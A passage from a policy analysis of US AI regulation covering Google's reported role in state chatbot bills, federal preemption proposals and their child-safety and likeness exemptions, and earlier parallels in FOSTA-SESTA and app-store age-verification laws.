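Many campaigners for children opposed the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) lists Montoya, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the National Parents Union among the opponents at the Senate hearing on 5 May. Healthier Colorado, the Colorado PTA and the state's Boys & Girls Clubs spoke in favour, and Children's Hospital Colorado asked for amendments. No AI company is listed among the speakers, but the list can't show who drafted the bill. A company may have worked through the nonprofits, or the nonprofits may equally have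 thought a modest law was better than none.

### What is known about Google's role

Google publicly supported the Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona bills, according to Transformer, and a Google representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on 18 March. The evidence that Google wrote any of the bills is weaker. Transformer inferred some form of coordination from their similar exemptions. Google and the sponsors did not respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role in the legislation.

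Transformer's one anonymous source made a narrower claim, that Colorado legislators might remove some exemptions. The House did remove the embedded-chatbot exclusion, but that does not show who wrote it.

Bagchi said he had not seen a model bill, but he described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers. That consistency would also explain why the bills are so similar. If Google asks for the same few clauses in every state, it may get much the same result as by supplying a whole bill, and each sponsor can truthfully deny using a company's draft.

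Google may have supported exemptions because it sincerely wanted a law that focused on companion chatbots and exempted email assistants. That would not explain the limits on private lawsuits, which matter just as much for companion chatbots. Google had a direct interest in those limits. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Google and Character.AI settled lawsuits in January 2026 and that Kentucky's attorney general had sued Character.AI.

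Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who campaigned for a different bill in Hawaii, feared that weak laws would leave legislators feeling "like they did their job". If he is right, a weak law could benefit a company even if it didn't exempt the company's products, because legislators would be less likely to pass a stricter one.

### What happened to the bills

Polis signed Colorado's bill on 29 May. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon among the eleven states with chatbot laws by June, but not Hawaii or Arizona. Because the list is by state rather than by bill, Nebraska's law may have come from a bill other than LB 1185, which had seemed likely to die in committee. Idaho's law may also have moved away from any template, since IAPP's *A view from DC* calls it "unique".

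| State and bill | Google's support reported by Transformer | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon SB 1546 | No | Enacted 31 March 2026 |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | No | Signed 29 May 2026 after major amendments |
| Georgia SB 540 | No | Passed the Senate on 6 March; the state had a chatbot law by June, probably this one |
| Idaho SB 1297 | No | Awaiting a second Senate reading on 18 March; the state had a chatbot law by June, probably this one |
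| Nebraska LB 1185 | Yes | Stuck in committee in March; the state had a chatbot law by June, possibly through another bill |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Yes | Passed the Senate and had a House hearing in March; not law by June |
| Arizona HB 2311 | Yes | Passed the House and a Senate committee by 17 March; not law by June |

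## Child-safety and likeness exemptions in plans to block state AI laws

Companies that want a say in chatbot rules have had to argue over definitions, exemptions and penalties in one state legislature after another. A federal law that blocked, or preempted, state AI rules would spare them that work. But laws that protect children from chatbots, or singers from copies of their voices, are popular in both parties, so supporters of preemption have to decide how to treat them. Since 2025, legislators and the White House have tried several kinds of exemption.

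### The 2025 moratorium

On 22 May 2025, the House passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One section would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI. It had no separate exemption for child safety or likeness, but states could still have enforced provisions with criminal penalties and rules that treated AI like any other technology. They could therefore have kept prosecuting people who published sexual deepfakes. California's SB 243, which relies on lawsuits by injured people rather than criminal penalties, would probably have been unenforceable from the day it took effect.

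Senate Republicans were using a procedure that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority, but only if each provision concerns federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. A later version applied to $500 million in new funding, although opponents feared it also put states' existing broadband grants at risk.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had her own reasons to object to the moratorium. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians' voices from AI copies, and she sponsored both the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and NO FAKES. On 29 June, she and Cruz announced a deal that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. A law was exempt only if it placed no "undue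 or disproportionate burden" on AI.

That qualifier made the exemption unreliable. A safety law for chatbots burdens chatbot companies and hardly anyone else, so a company could call almost any such law disproportionate. Courts would have had to decide law by law how much burden was too much. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, argued that the deal would give technology companies a new shield against lawsuits and state regulation.

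Blackburn abandoned the deal the day after announcing it. She said the language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection and could let large technology companies keep exploiting children and artists. She also wanted Congress to pass KOSA and a privacy law before it blocked state AI laws, and rewording the qualifier would not have met that demand.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because once the moratorium was certain to lose, senators who had supported it gained nothing by voting for it. Still, opposition was broad. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans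 among the opponents, and Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* adds governors and child-safety groups.

Industry groups backed the moratorium, according to Biometric Update, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year version as too blunt. The exemption came from a negotiation between Senator Cruz, who wanted to save the moratorium, and Senator Blackburn, who wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians.

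### The executive order and the White House framework

In November 2025, Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Kleinman, in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*, blamed "a handful of Silicon Valley executives" for the attempt, but this is an opponent's commentary and weak evidence about any particular company. The attempt failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

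Trump then acted without Congress, telling the attorney general in an executive order of 11 December to set up a team solely to sue states over their AI laws. States whose laws were judged "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money, much as they would have under the Senate's moratorium. The technology industry welcomed the funding condition, while Democrats and some of Trump's supporters opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

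The order told White House officials to draft a preemption law for Congress that would not override lawful state rules on child safety. It put no such limit on the task force or the funding condition, and it did not mention likeness laws among the exemptions.

The administration's best-known legal challenge so far has been to Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems rather than child safety or likeness. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over the law. Colorado replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July, the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt conflicting laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no such power.

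The White House gave Congress its proposed AI framework on 20 March 2026. Biometric Update reported that states would keep their traditional powers to protect children and consumers, prevent fraud, control zoning for AI infrastructure, and govern their own use of AI. The framework left child safety mostly to the states but recommended that Congress take over likeness protection by passing a federal law on digital replicas.

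Matt Schruers, the CCIA's chief executive, said that day that the framework "underscores the urgency" of advancing American leadership in AI. He also warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge". Neither remark was about the child-safety exemption. EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

The White House's reasons for wanting preemption were not always the same as the companies'. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the administration mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and dealt with the issue by trying to preempt state safety laws. In February, the administration opposed Utah's HB 286 despite the bill's child protection plan.

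### Trading preemption for child-safety bills

Blackburn returned to preemption in March 2026 with her own bill. It would override state laws only where they conflicted with it, and it included both KOSA and NO FAKES, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that House Democrats introduced a competing bill the same day to defend the states' right to make AI laws.

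By June, Blackburn was leading the Senate talks over the White House's trade. The package could include KOSA, NO FAKES and the App Store Accountability Act. Some platforms support the app-store bill because it would give app stores more responsibility for checking users' ages. Staff from offices including those connected to Trump's chief of staff and Melania Trump met child-safety groups and reportedly expressed support for KOSA and the app-store bill. But a White House official told reporters that the administration had no formal position on the proposals under discussion.

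It is unclear how much state law the package would have blocked. Stan reported a three-year block on state AI regulation. Blackburn's office, however, told Biometric Update that preemption would depend on subject matter, so the package would displace only state laws in the areas it covered.

On that description, the trade would have reversed the 2025 exemption. A package limited to bills on children, app stores and digital replicas would have displaced state laws on those subjects and left SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force. AI developers would have gained little protection from those two laws unless the package also regulated frontier models. The appeal for Blackburn is clearer, because Tennessee's children and musicians would have had federal protection before losing any state protection.

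OpenAI has endorsed both KOSA and NO FAKES, but that does not mean it wanted to trade them for preemption. Policy analysts said in May that large technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The analysts were describing the industry in general, not any company's view of the June package.

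The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours preemption, opposed pairing it with child-safety and likeness bills. Ash Johnson, its senior policy manager, said this "could sabotage the ongoing debate" on all of them, and she wanted Congress to pass preemption by itself. House Republicans were also preparing a separate children's package that would probably leave out KOSA's duty of care and the age-verification bills, so even the president's party had not agreed on what to offer.

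### The House draft and the line between building and using AI

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have regulated what happened after a company deployed a model.

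The draft therefore separated state laws by the stage of a model's life they regulated rather than the kind of harm they addressed. California's chatbot and deepfake pornography laws would have survived, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But part of SB 942, the state's labelling law, would have been preempted because it requires watermarking to be built into generators. Trahan's office said the draft would also preempt a California law on training data and "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

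The line between development and deployment can be hard to draw for chatbots. Suppose a state bans chatbots from simulating romance with children. The banned conversations happen after deployment, but a company may have to retrain its model to prevent them. It could then argue in court that the state was regulating development.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned Congress of this kind of dispute. They wrote that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that the signatories were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent.

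AI safety groups preferred the draft's federal duties to its preemption clause. Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Washington Examiner reported that industry, labour and civil society groups all raised objections.

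### What the FRONTIER Act would bar

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. In section 9(b) of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states may not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how developers assess and manage catastrophic risks;
- outside audits of that work;
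- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The sponsors aimed the clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. "New" therefore seems to include obligations that those laws already impose. Section 9 has no three-year limit.

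The bill would replace the state laws with stricter federal ones. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits. The largest would also need a licensed outside assessor to report at least every six months. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and penalties for many violations could reach $1 million a day. A developer that wants to avoid frontier regulation would therefore have little reason to support the bill.

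The savings clause protects state laws on harms to minors from the use of AI. It lists sexually explicit content, self-harm, exploitation, age verification, parental controls and "similar matters". Unlike the Blackburn–Cruz exemption, it does not depend on how heavily a law burdens AI. It is also stronger than the bill's protection for state rules on deployers and users, which applies only if those rules put no substantive obligations on how developers build, test and release models.

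Most child-safety laws would not need the clause, because section 9(b) is mainly about catastrophic risk. But the incident-reporting ban is broader and covers any "material failure of a safety mitigation", which could include a chatbot's failure to block advice on suicide. A state could still make developers report such failures when the user was a child. If the user was an adult, the developer could argue that the ban applied, although a court might decide that Congress meant it to cover only frontier risks.

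The clause would have split Utah's HB 286. The state could have required the bill's child protection plan for chatbots, but section 9(b) would have barred its public safety plan and incident reports. Likeness laws have no savings clause and would seldom need one, because they rarely require the disclosures, audits or reports that section 9(b) covers.

| Plan | What states would lose | Child-safety laws | Likeness laws |
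|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforcement of AI laws for ten years | No specific exemption | No specific exemption |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | Enforcement for five years, as a condition of federal money | Exempt unless unduly or disproportionately burdensome | Same as child safety |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Some broadband money, and laws struck down in court | Exempt only from the planned legislation | No exemption |
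| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that conflict with a national standard | States keep power to protect children | Federal law recommended |
| Senate package talks, June 2026 | Laws on the subjects the package covers, according to Blackburn's office | Possibly displaced by federal law | Possibly displaced by federal law |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development for three years | Mostly spared as rules on deployment | Mostly spared as rules on deployment |
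| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier disclosure, audit and incident-reporting laws | Exempt without a burden test | Mostly outside the ban |

The narrower clause won over several critics. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Section 9 sets no delay for preemption, but the largest developers would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the government licensed the first suitable one, so the gap between state and federal rules could be long.

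None of the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted was an AI developer or technology trade association, but that doesn't show that companies opposed the bill. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers already supported disclosure and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The proposal for a federal floor

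On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that includes what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect people more. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. A state law with a faster deadline but a narrower definition of an incident would be harder to judge, and the outline left open who would decide.

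The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

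They will then have a Democratic House to work with, but quick passage looks unlikely. Keith reported that at the panel on 1 December, EPIC's Alan Butler did not expect a federal AI bill to become law within a year, and Schruers expected some progress but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

A floor would give companies much less than the July bill, because developers would have to follow any stricter state rules on frontier disclosure, audits and incident reports as well as the federal ones, instead of a single set. Schruers said the aim was a "harmonized national approach" and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective, but it is hard to see how a floor would harmonize the rules.

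### Exemptions as the price of votes

The 2025 exemption looks like a concession made to win votes. The House text had no exemption for child safety or likeness. Cruz accepted one when the moratorium was in trouble in the Senate, and it covered issues important to the senator he was negotiating with. The June 2026 package was openly a trade, though the White House and Blackburn may have wanted different things from it.

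A company that wants preemption can gain from such an exemption even if it dislikes the exempted laws. Suppose state frontier laws cost Solo, the invented developer without a platform, $11.5 million a year and state child-safety laws cost it $4 million. A moratorium on both with a 5% chance of passing would save Solo an expected $775,000 a year. If exempting child-safety laws raised the chance to 20%, the expected saving would be $2.3 million.

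Trade associations' statements about child-safety laws also fit this reading. At the December panel, Schruers gave conflicting online-safety rules as an example of the patchwork problem, since some laws require age checks while restricting the personal data that companies could use for them. The federal plans would mostly leave such laws to the states. The CCIA also opposed California's SB 1119 unless legislators amended it. The CCIA seems to want national rules for child safety too, so it would probably see an exemption as a concession.

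In November 2025, the CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The CCIA has not estimated the cost of the exemptions.

### Exemptions as a division of labour

There is also a principled case for treating the two kinds of law differently. A model trained in California could help someone attack a power grid in Ohio, and 50 separate audits of the same model would repeat a lot of work. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". But states have long protected children and prosecuted fraud. OpenAI made much the same distinction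 in its 2024 letter against SB 1047, months before anyone needed votes for a moratorium.

However, chatbots cross state lines as easily as frontier models do, so if differing state rules are costly for frontier models, they are costly for chatbots too. The principle also does not explain why the White House wanted states to keep their powers over child safety but asked Congress for a national law on likeness.

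The division makes sense only if Congress does its share. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state frontier laws without replacing them with federal ones. Someone who believed Congress should handle catastrophic risk could still have opposed the moratorium, because it would have left nobody handling that risk. The FRONTIER Act fits the principle much better, since it pairs preemption with federal duties on the same subjects and leaves child-safety laws alone.

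Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, accepts the division between state and federal authority but opposes broad preemption. At the December panel he said states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still plans to bring back his own frontier bill because, in his view, states have stepped in where Congress has not acted. He also objected to the three-year freeze proposed in June, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI".

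Fiefia can consistently think that Congress is the right body to regulate frontier models and want Utah to do it until Congress acts. He also signed the June letter, which warned about lawsuits. That warning applies even to a well-drawn division, because companies can go to court over which side of the line a state law falls on. Trahan's floor would answer much of this objection by letting Utah keep a stricter law after Congress acted, but it would also remove most of the uniformity the CCIA wants from a federal law.

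## Earlier cases: FOSTA-SESTA and app-store age checks

The App Store Accountability Act, which the White House considered trading for preemption in June 2026, grew out of a dispute over which technology companies should check children's ages. Meta backs such laws, which would leave most of the work to Apple and Google. Internet companies had earlier endorsed the bill that became FOSTA-SESTA in 2018, even though they would have to obey it themselves. Companies had different reasons for supporting regulation in the two cases, and AI developers share only some of them.

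### How internet companies came to support FOSTA-SESTA

In August 2017, Senator Rob Portman introduced the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), partly in response to an investigation of the advertising site Backpage.com. The bill proposed an exception to Section 230, which gives websites immunity for users' posts, so that victims and prosecutors could take sites to court for facilitating sex trafficking. Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter opposed the bill that month through their trade association, the Internet Association, according to Gizmodo Australia.

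The first technology companies to support SESTA, Oracle, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and IBM, had little to lose because none of them ran a large site for users' posts. Oracle, which sells business software and competes with Google, broke with most of the industry in early September. In a letter to the sponsors, quoted by Fortune (2017), it denied that the bill would "usher the end of the internet". Hewlett Packard Enterprise's general counsel, Schultz (2017), sent a similar letter on 18 September. InsideSources lists 21st Century Fox and Disney as the next supporters, followed by IBM. Axios' *IBM breaks with Google, Facebook to support sex-trafficking bill* noted that the endorsement separated IBM from the big platforms. IBM was also an early supporter of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which likewise required little of the company.

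The Internet Association had begun bargaining by then. Its general counsel, Abigail Slater, presented its position to the Senate Commerce Committee on 19 September (Slater, 2017, *Testimony of Abigail Slater*). According to Next TV's *Computer Cos. to Hill*, the association would accept an amendment that let victims sue online companies with demonstrated "knowledge and intent" to facilitate trafficking.

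On 3 November, the association reversed its position and endorsed SESTA after a compromise with the sponsors, according to AFP's *US tech firms back Bill on human trafficking* in the Jamaica Observer (2017). Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, publicly backed the bill the following week.

The companies had two obvious reasons to change their minds. One was the bill's new text. The association's *Statement In Support Of The Bipartisan Compromise To The Stop Enabling Sex* credited "important changes", while The Hill's *Facebook backs Senate sex trafficking bill* called the changes technical. The American Civil Liberties Union had no reason to exaggerate the compromise's benefits, so its opinion is probably the most useful. In a letter of 7 November, the ACLU (2017) still opposed the bill but expected "meaningful improvements" from the amendment.

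The other reason was political pressure. The Hill pointed out that the association's reversal came after Facebook, Google and Twitter had spent two days answering legislators' questions about Russian disinformation in the 2016 election. Companies facing those questions had good reason to avoid also being seen as defenders of sex traffickers. But the association had been seeking a deal since September, so the hearings don't explain why it wanted one, though they may explain why it settled when it did.

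The Internet Association's endorsement probably improved SESTA's chances. A press report reposted by Consumer Watchdog said that people had expected the industry's opposition to be a major obstacle. After the association reversed its position, the Senate committee approved the bill by voice vote without debate, according to Techdirt's *Will Sheryl Sandberg And Facebook Help Small Websites Threatened By SESTA?* (2017). The association's members helped pass a bill that increased their own legal exposure, whereas most of the platforms that endorsed TAKE IT DOWN in April 2025 backed a bill that was already likely to pass.

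Techdirt mainly complained that smaller sites, unlike Facebook and Google, could not handle the consequences. Facebook may therefore have expected an advantage over smaller competitors, but this is a critic's argument, not evidence of Facebook's intent.

In December 2017, the Internet Association also endorsed a House bill, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), but only "as amended" by the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee (*Statement In Support Of Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex*, 2017). CCIA (2017) backed the same amendment because it offered new tools against criminals while preserving the law that tech companies relied on to host users' posts. The law enacted in April 2018 drew on both bills, which is why it is called FOSTA-SESTA.

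### What happened after FOSTA-SESTA

GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, found that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new law's criminal provision in three years. Prosecutors told the auditors that the law was new and that other laws had worked well. Reason reports that the Justice Department had filed at least 11 cases against sex-advertising platforms since 2014 and preferred to bring charges of money laundering and racketeering.

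No court had awarded victims civil damages under the provision by March 2021, according to GAO findings quoted in Techdirt's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230, New GAO Report Points Out* (2021). Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told Filter that it "may be premature" to call the law useless after only three years.

The law may also have made investigations harder. The New Republic quotes GAO's finding that platforms had moved overseas and adopted complex payment systems, which made it harder to gather evidence against their operators. Brookings, a think tank, cites studies suggesting that sex workers faced greater danger after losing the websites they had used to advertise and communicate, because some had to work on the street. It is hard to say how much of this harm FOSTA-SESTA caused because, as GAO noted, federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest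 site in the market, the same month the law took effect.

Facebook's support for SESTA does not appear to have spared it from later regulation. Legislators were still proposing changes to Section 230 in 2021. Congress later held hearings on children's online safety, and several states have required social media platforms to verify users' ages. Facebook might have faced more regulation if it had opposed SESTA to the end, but nobody has shown that legislators offered it anything beyond changes to the bill.

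### Moving age checks from apps to app stores

Utah passed the first App Store Accountability Act in 2025, and Texas and Louisiana soon passed similar laws. McDermott Will & Schulte's *App Store Accountability Acts*, a law firm's guide, describes the main duties. The app store must verify the age category of each person who opens an account, link a minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the minor can download an app or buy anything in one. It must also share the user's age category with the app's developer.

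Developers must also rate their apps by age, explain the ratings and tell the store about significant changes. But they can rely on the store for the most expensive and sensitive part, finding out how old people are. A federal bill from Senator Mike Lee of Utah would also make app stores responsible for age checks.

Meta lobbied for the app-store age-check laws in Utah and Louisiana, and by July 2025 legislators in 20 states had introduced similar proposals with its backing. X and Snap, which also run social media apps, joined Meta in supporting the laws. Meta compares an app store to a liquor store that checks its customers' IDs. Apple replies that the app store is the mall and Meta is the liquor store, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025). Google accused Meta of trying to "offload" its own responsibility for children.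 Apple has also objected on privacy grounds, saying the Texas law would force people to hand over sensitive information just to download an app, according to BGR's *Apple's App Store Now Requires Age Verification, But Only In One State*.

If a state doesn't pass an app-store age-check law, the likely alternative is often a law that applies to Meta itself. Insurance Journal counted at least eight states that had passed laws since 2024 requiring social media platforms to verify ages and protect minors. Ohio legislators considered both kinds of law at once. Bloomberg Government's *Developers Worry About Compliance With Texas App Store Law* reported that Google and Meta lobbied on opposite sides.

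### What Duo gains when the store does the checking

An invented example shows how much can depend on who does the checking. Suppose a state is choosing between the two designs. Duo, the company with a video platform and an AI model, has 10 million users there. Another company, Gate, runs an app store with 12 million account holders and a video app with 4 million users. Each age check costs 50 cents. If the store does the checking, each app maker still spends $500,000 to rate its app and use the store's age data.

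| Design | Cost to Duo | Cost to Gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each app checks its own users | $5 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| The app store checks everyone | $0.5 million | $6.5 million | $7 million |

The total cost is the same, but the second design moves $4.5 million of it from Duo to Gate. Duo could spend up to that amount lobbying for the second design and still save money, and Gate could spend as much lobbying for the first.

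Unlike the winning firm in Kennard's model, Duo benefits even if its rival loses no customers, because Gate does work that Duo would otherwise have to do.

Duo would still prefer no law at all, since the app-store law costs it $500,000. If its support made that law 20 percentage points more likely to pass, its expected cost would rise by $100,000. To offset this, the chance of the $5 million alternative would have to fall by at least two points as a result. Duo's support would then be a strategic concession, in which it accepts the cheaper rule in place of the more expensive one.

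The same figures also support Meta's public argument. If the state had ten apps of Duo's size instead of one, separate checks would cost $52 million in total, while a single check by the store would cut the total to $11.5 million. Fewer companies would also hold copies of people's identity documents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) warns that people who have to send such documents to dozens of platforms face serious privacy and security risks. Meta's preferred design could therefore be better for the public even if Meta supports it to save money.

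### Allies, associations and reported funding

The dispute has divided the companies' trade associations. Meta left the Chamber of Progress in 2024, and the group has since opposed age verification more aggressively. Meta also tried unsuccessfully to persuade the CCIA to stop fighting bills that Meta supported, according to two people familiar with the discussions. In April 2025, Meta formed a coalition with Spotify and the dating company Match Group to oppose Apple and Google.

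Meta helps fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, which campaigns for app-store age checks, according to three people cited in an Insurance Journal report. Neither Meta nor the alliance directly answered questions about funding, though Meta said they had worked together. The alliance says it includes more than 100 organisations and child-safety advocates, many of whom may support the laws regardless of who funds the campaign. Apple funds the App Association, which ran advertisements in four states claiming that pornography companies were behind the bills. The adult industry's main lobby said it was not pushing for the bills.

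Meta's membership in a trade group also suggests that it does not support every form of age verification. Meta belongs to NetChoice, which sued over a 2023 Utah law that required social media companies to verify ages, and a court blocked the law in 2024. The lawsuit is only weak evidence of what Meta wants, because NetChoice opposes age verification no matter who has to do it. But Meta itself has publicly campaigned for laws that require app stores to do the checks.

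The split among large companies may have helped the bills pass. Joel Thayer, who supports app-store checks, said that bills die "when big tech acts as a monolith". Legislators who wanted age checks had support from some of the industry's largest companies.

### Google's support for California's design

California chose a cheaper design in AB 1043. A parent who sets up a device for a child enters the child's age or birth date. From 2027, the operating system must send apps a signal showing which of four age brackets the child is in. Nobody has to show an identity document, and minors don't need a parent's permission to download apps.

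The law's liability rules also favour Apple and Google. Operating system providers and app stores that try in good faith to comply are not liable for wrong signals or for what developers do with them. But a developer that receives a signal cannot claim ignorance of the user's age. It must act on the signal unless it has clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

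Google opposed the bill in July 2025, when a committee was about to remove its parental consent requirement (Bloomberg Government, *Google Opposes California App-store Age-check*, 2025). The Senate's changes also removed provisions on parental controls and "significantly" narrowed the bill (California Assembly, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, 2025). By 9 September, Google was calling it one of the most thoughtful approaches it had seen, and Meta praised it the same day for centralising age verification in app stores and operating systems (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support for Wicks’*, 2025). Apple was not among the supporters Wicks quoted.

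OpenAI, Snap and Pinterest also supported AB 1043. The companies hoped it would become a de facto national standard, according to *California age verification bill backed by Google, Meta, OpenAI heads to Newsom*. Such a standard would be much cheaper for Google than the Utah or Texas laws. Meta would still see the initial question about age moved to the device, but it would have to act on the answer.

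In 2026, Wicks proposed AB 1856, which would have extended the law to browsers and websites. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress objected, and so did the digital rights group EFF (2026), which feared more ID checks and personal data collection. The legislature dropped the extension and exempted open-source operating systems. It passed the bill in August, 69 to 0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026).

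Congress has a similar choice between designs. The website TechYes reports that the Parents Over Platforms Act, which the Chamber of Progress supports, competes with the federal App Store Accountability Act.

### The app-store laws in court

In December 2025, a federal judge blocked Texas's app-store age-verification law on free-speech grounds after challenges by the CCIA and a student group. JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025) notes that the same court had already found parts of another Texas law on children's internet use unconstitutional.

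On 4 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit's *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) let Texas enforce the law during the appeal. The district judge had applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law that restricts speech. The appeal judges thought this was probably a mistake, because downloading an app is a commercial transaction even when the app is free. They also called any burden on app stores and developers "minimal", since the law requires only "commercially reasonable" ways of checking ages. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) of 6 July left that decision in place without giving reasons. Neither court has finally decided whether the law is constitutional.

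Utah avoided a ruling by changing who could enforce its law. The CCIA sued in February 2026, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the law imposed "a broad censorship regime on mobile apps". Legislators then removed the state's power to enforce the law, so only families could enforce it, by suing. With no state enforcement left to block, the CCIA withdrew its case in April and said it had achieved its objective. But the amendments also extended the law to pre-installed apps and existing accounts, according to Deseret News (2026). The bill's sponsor, Todd Weiler, claimed companies were "terrified" of private lawsuits.

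Alabama's legislature passed a similar law unanimously in February 2026. The CCIA sued in October, though Meta had testified for the bill and signed a letter of support with X and Snap. *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* (Everett, 2026) reports that the attorney general is still collecting advice on how to verify ages. Comments are due by 8 January 2027, a week after the law takes effect.

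| Law | Who establishes the user's age | Parental consent for downloads | Role of state officials | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | App store verifies it | Required for minors | None; families can sue | Main duties start 6 May 2027; CCIA has dropped its case |
| Texas | App store verifies it | Required for minors | Attorney general enforces | Enforceable since June 2026, pending appeal |
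| Alabama | App store verifies it | Required for minors | Attorney general writes rules on age checks | Starts 1 January 2027; CCIA has sued |
| California (AB 1043) | Parent enters it during device setup | Not required | Attorney general enforces | Starts in 2027 |

### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

OpenAI's support for Adam's Law is the closest AI parallel to the Internet Association's support for FOSTA-SESTA, because both came amid public pressure and late amendments. But the last amendments explain less of OpenAI's support, because it had accepted audits and age checks months earlier.

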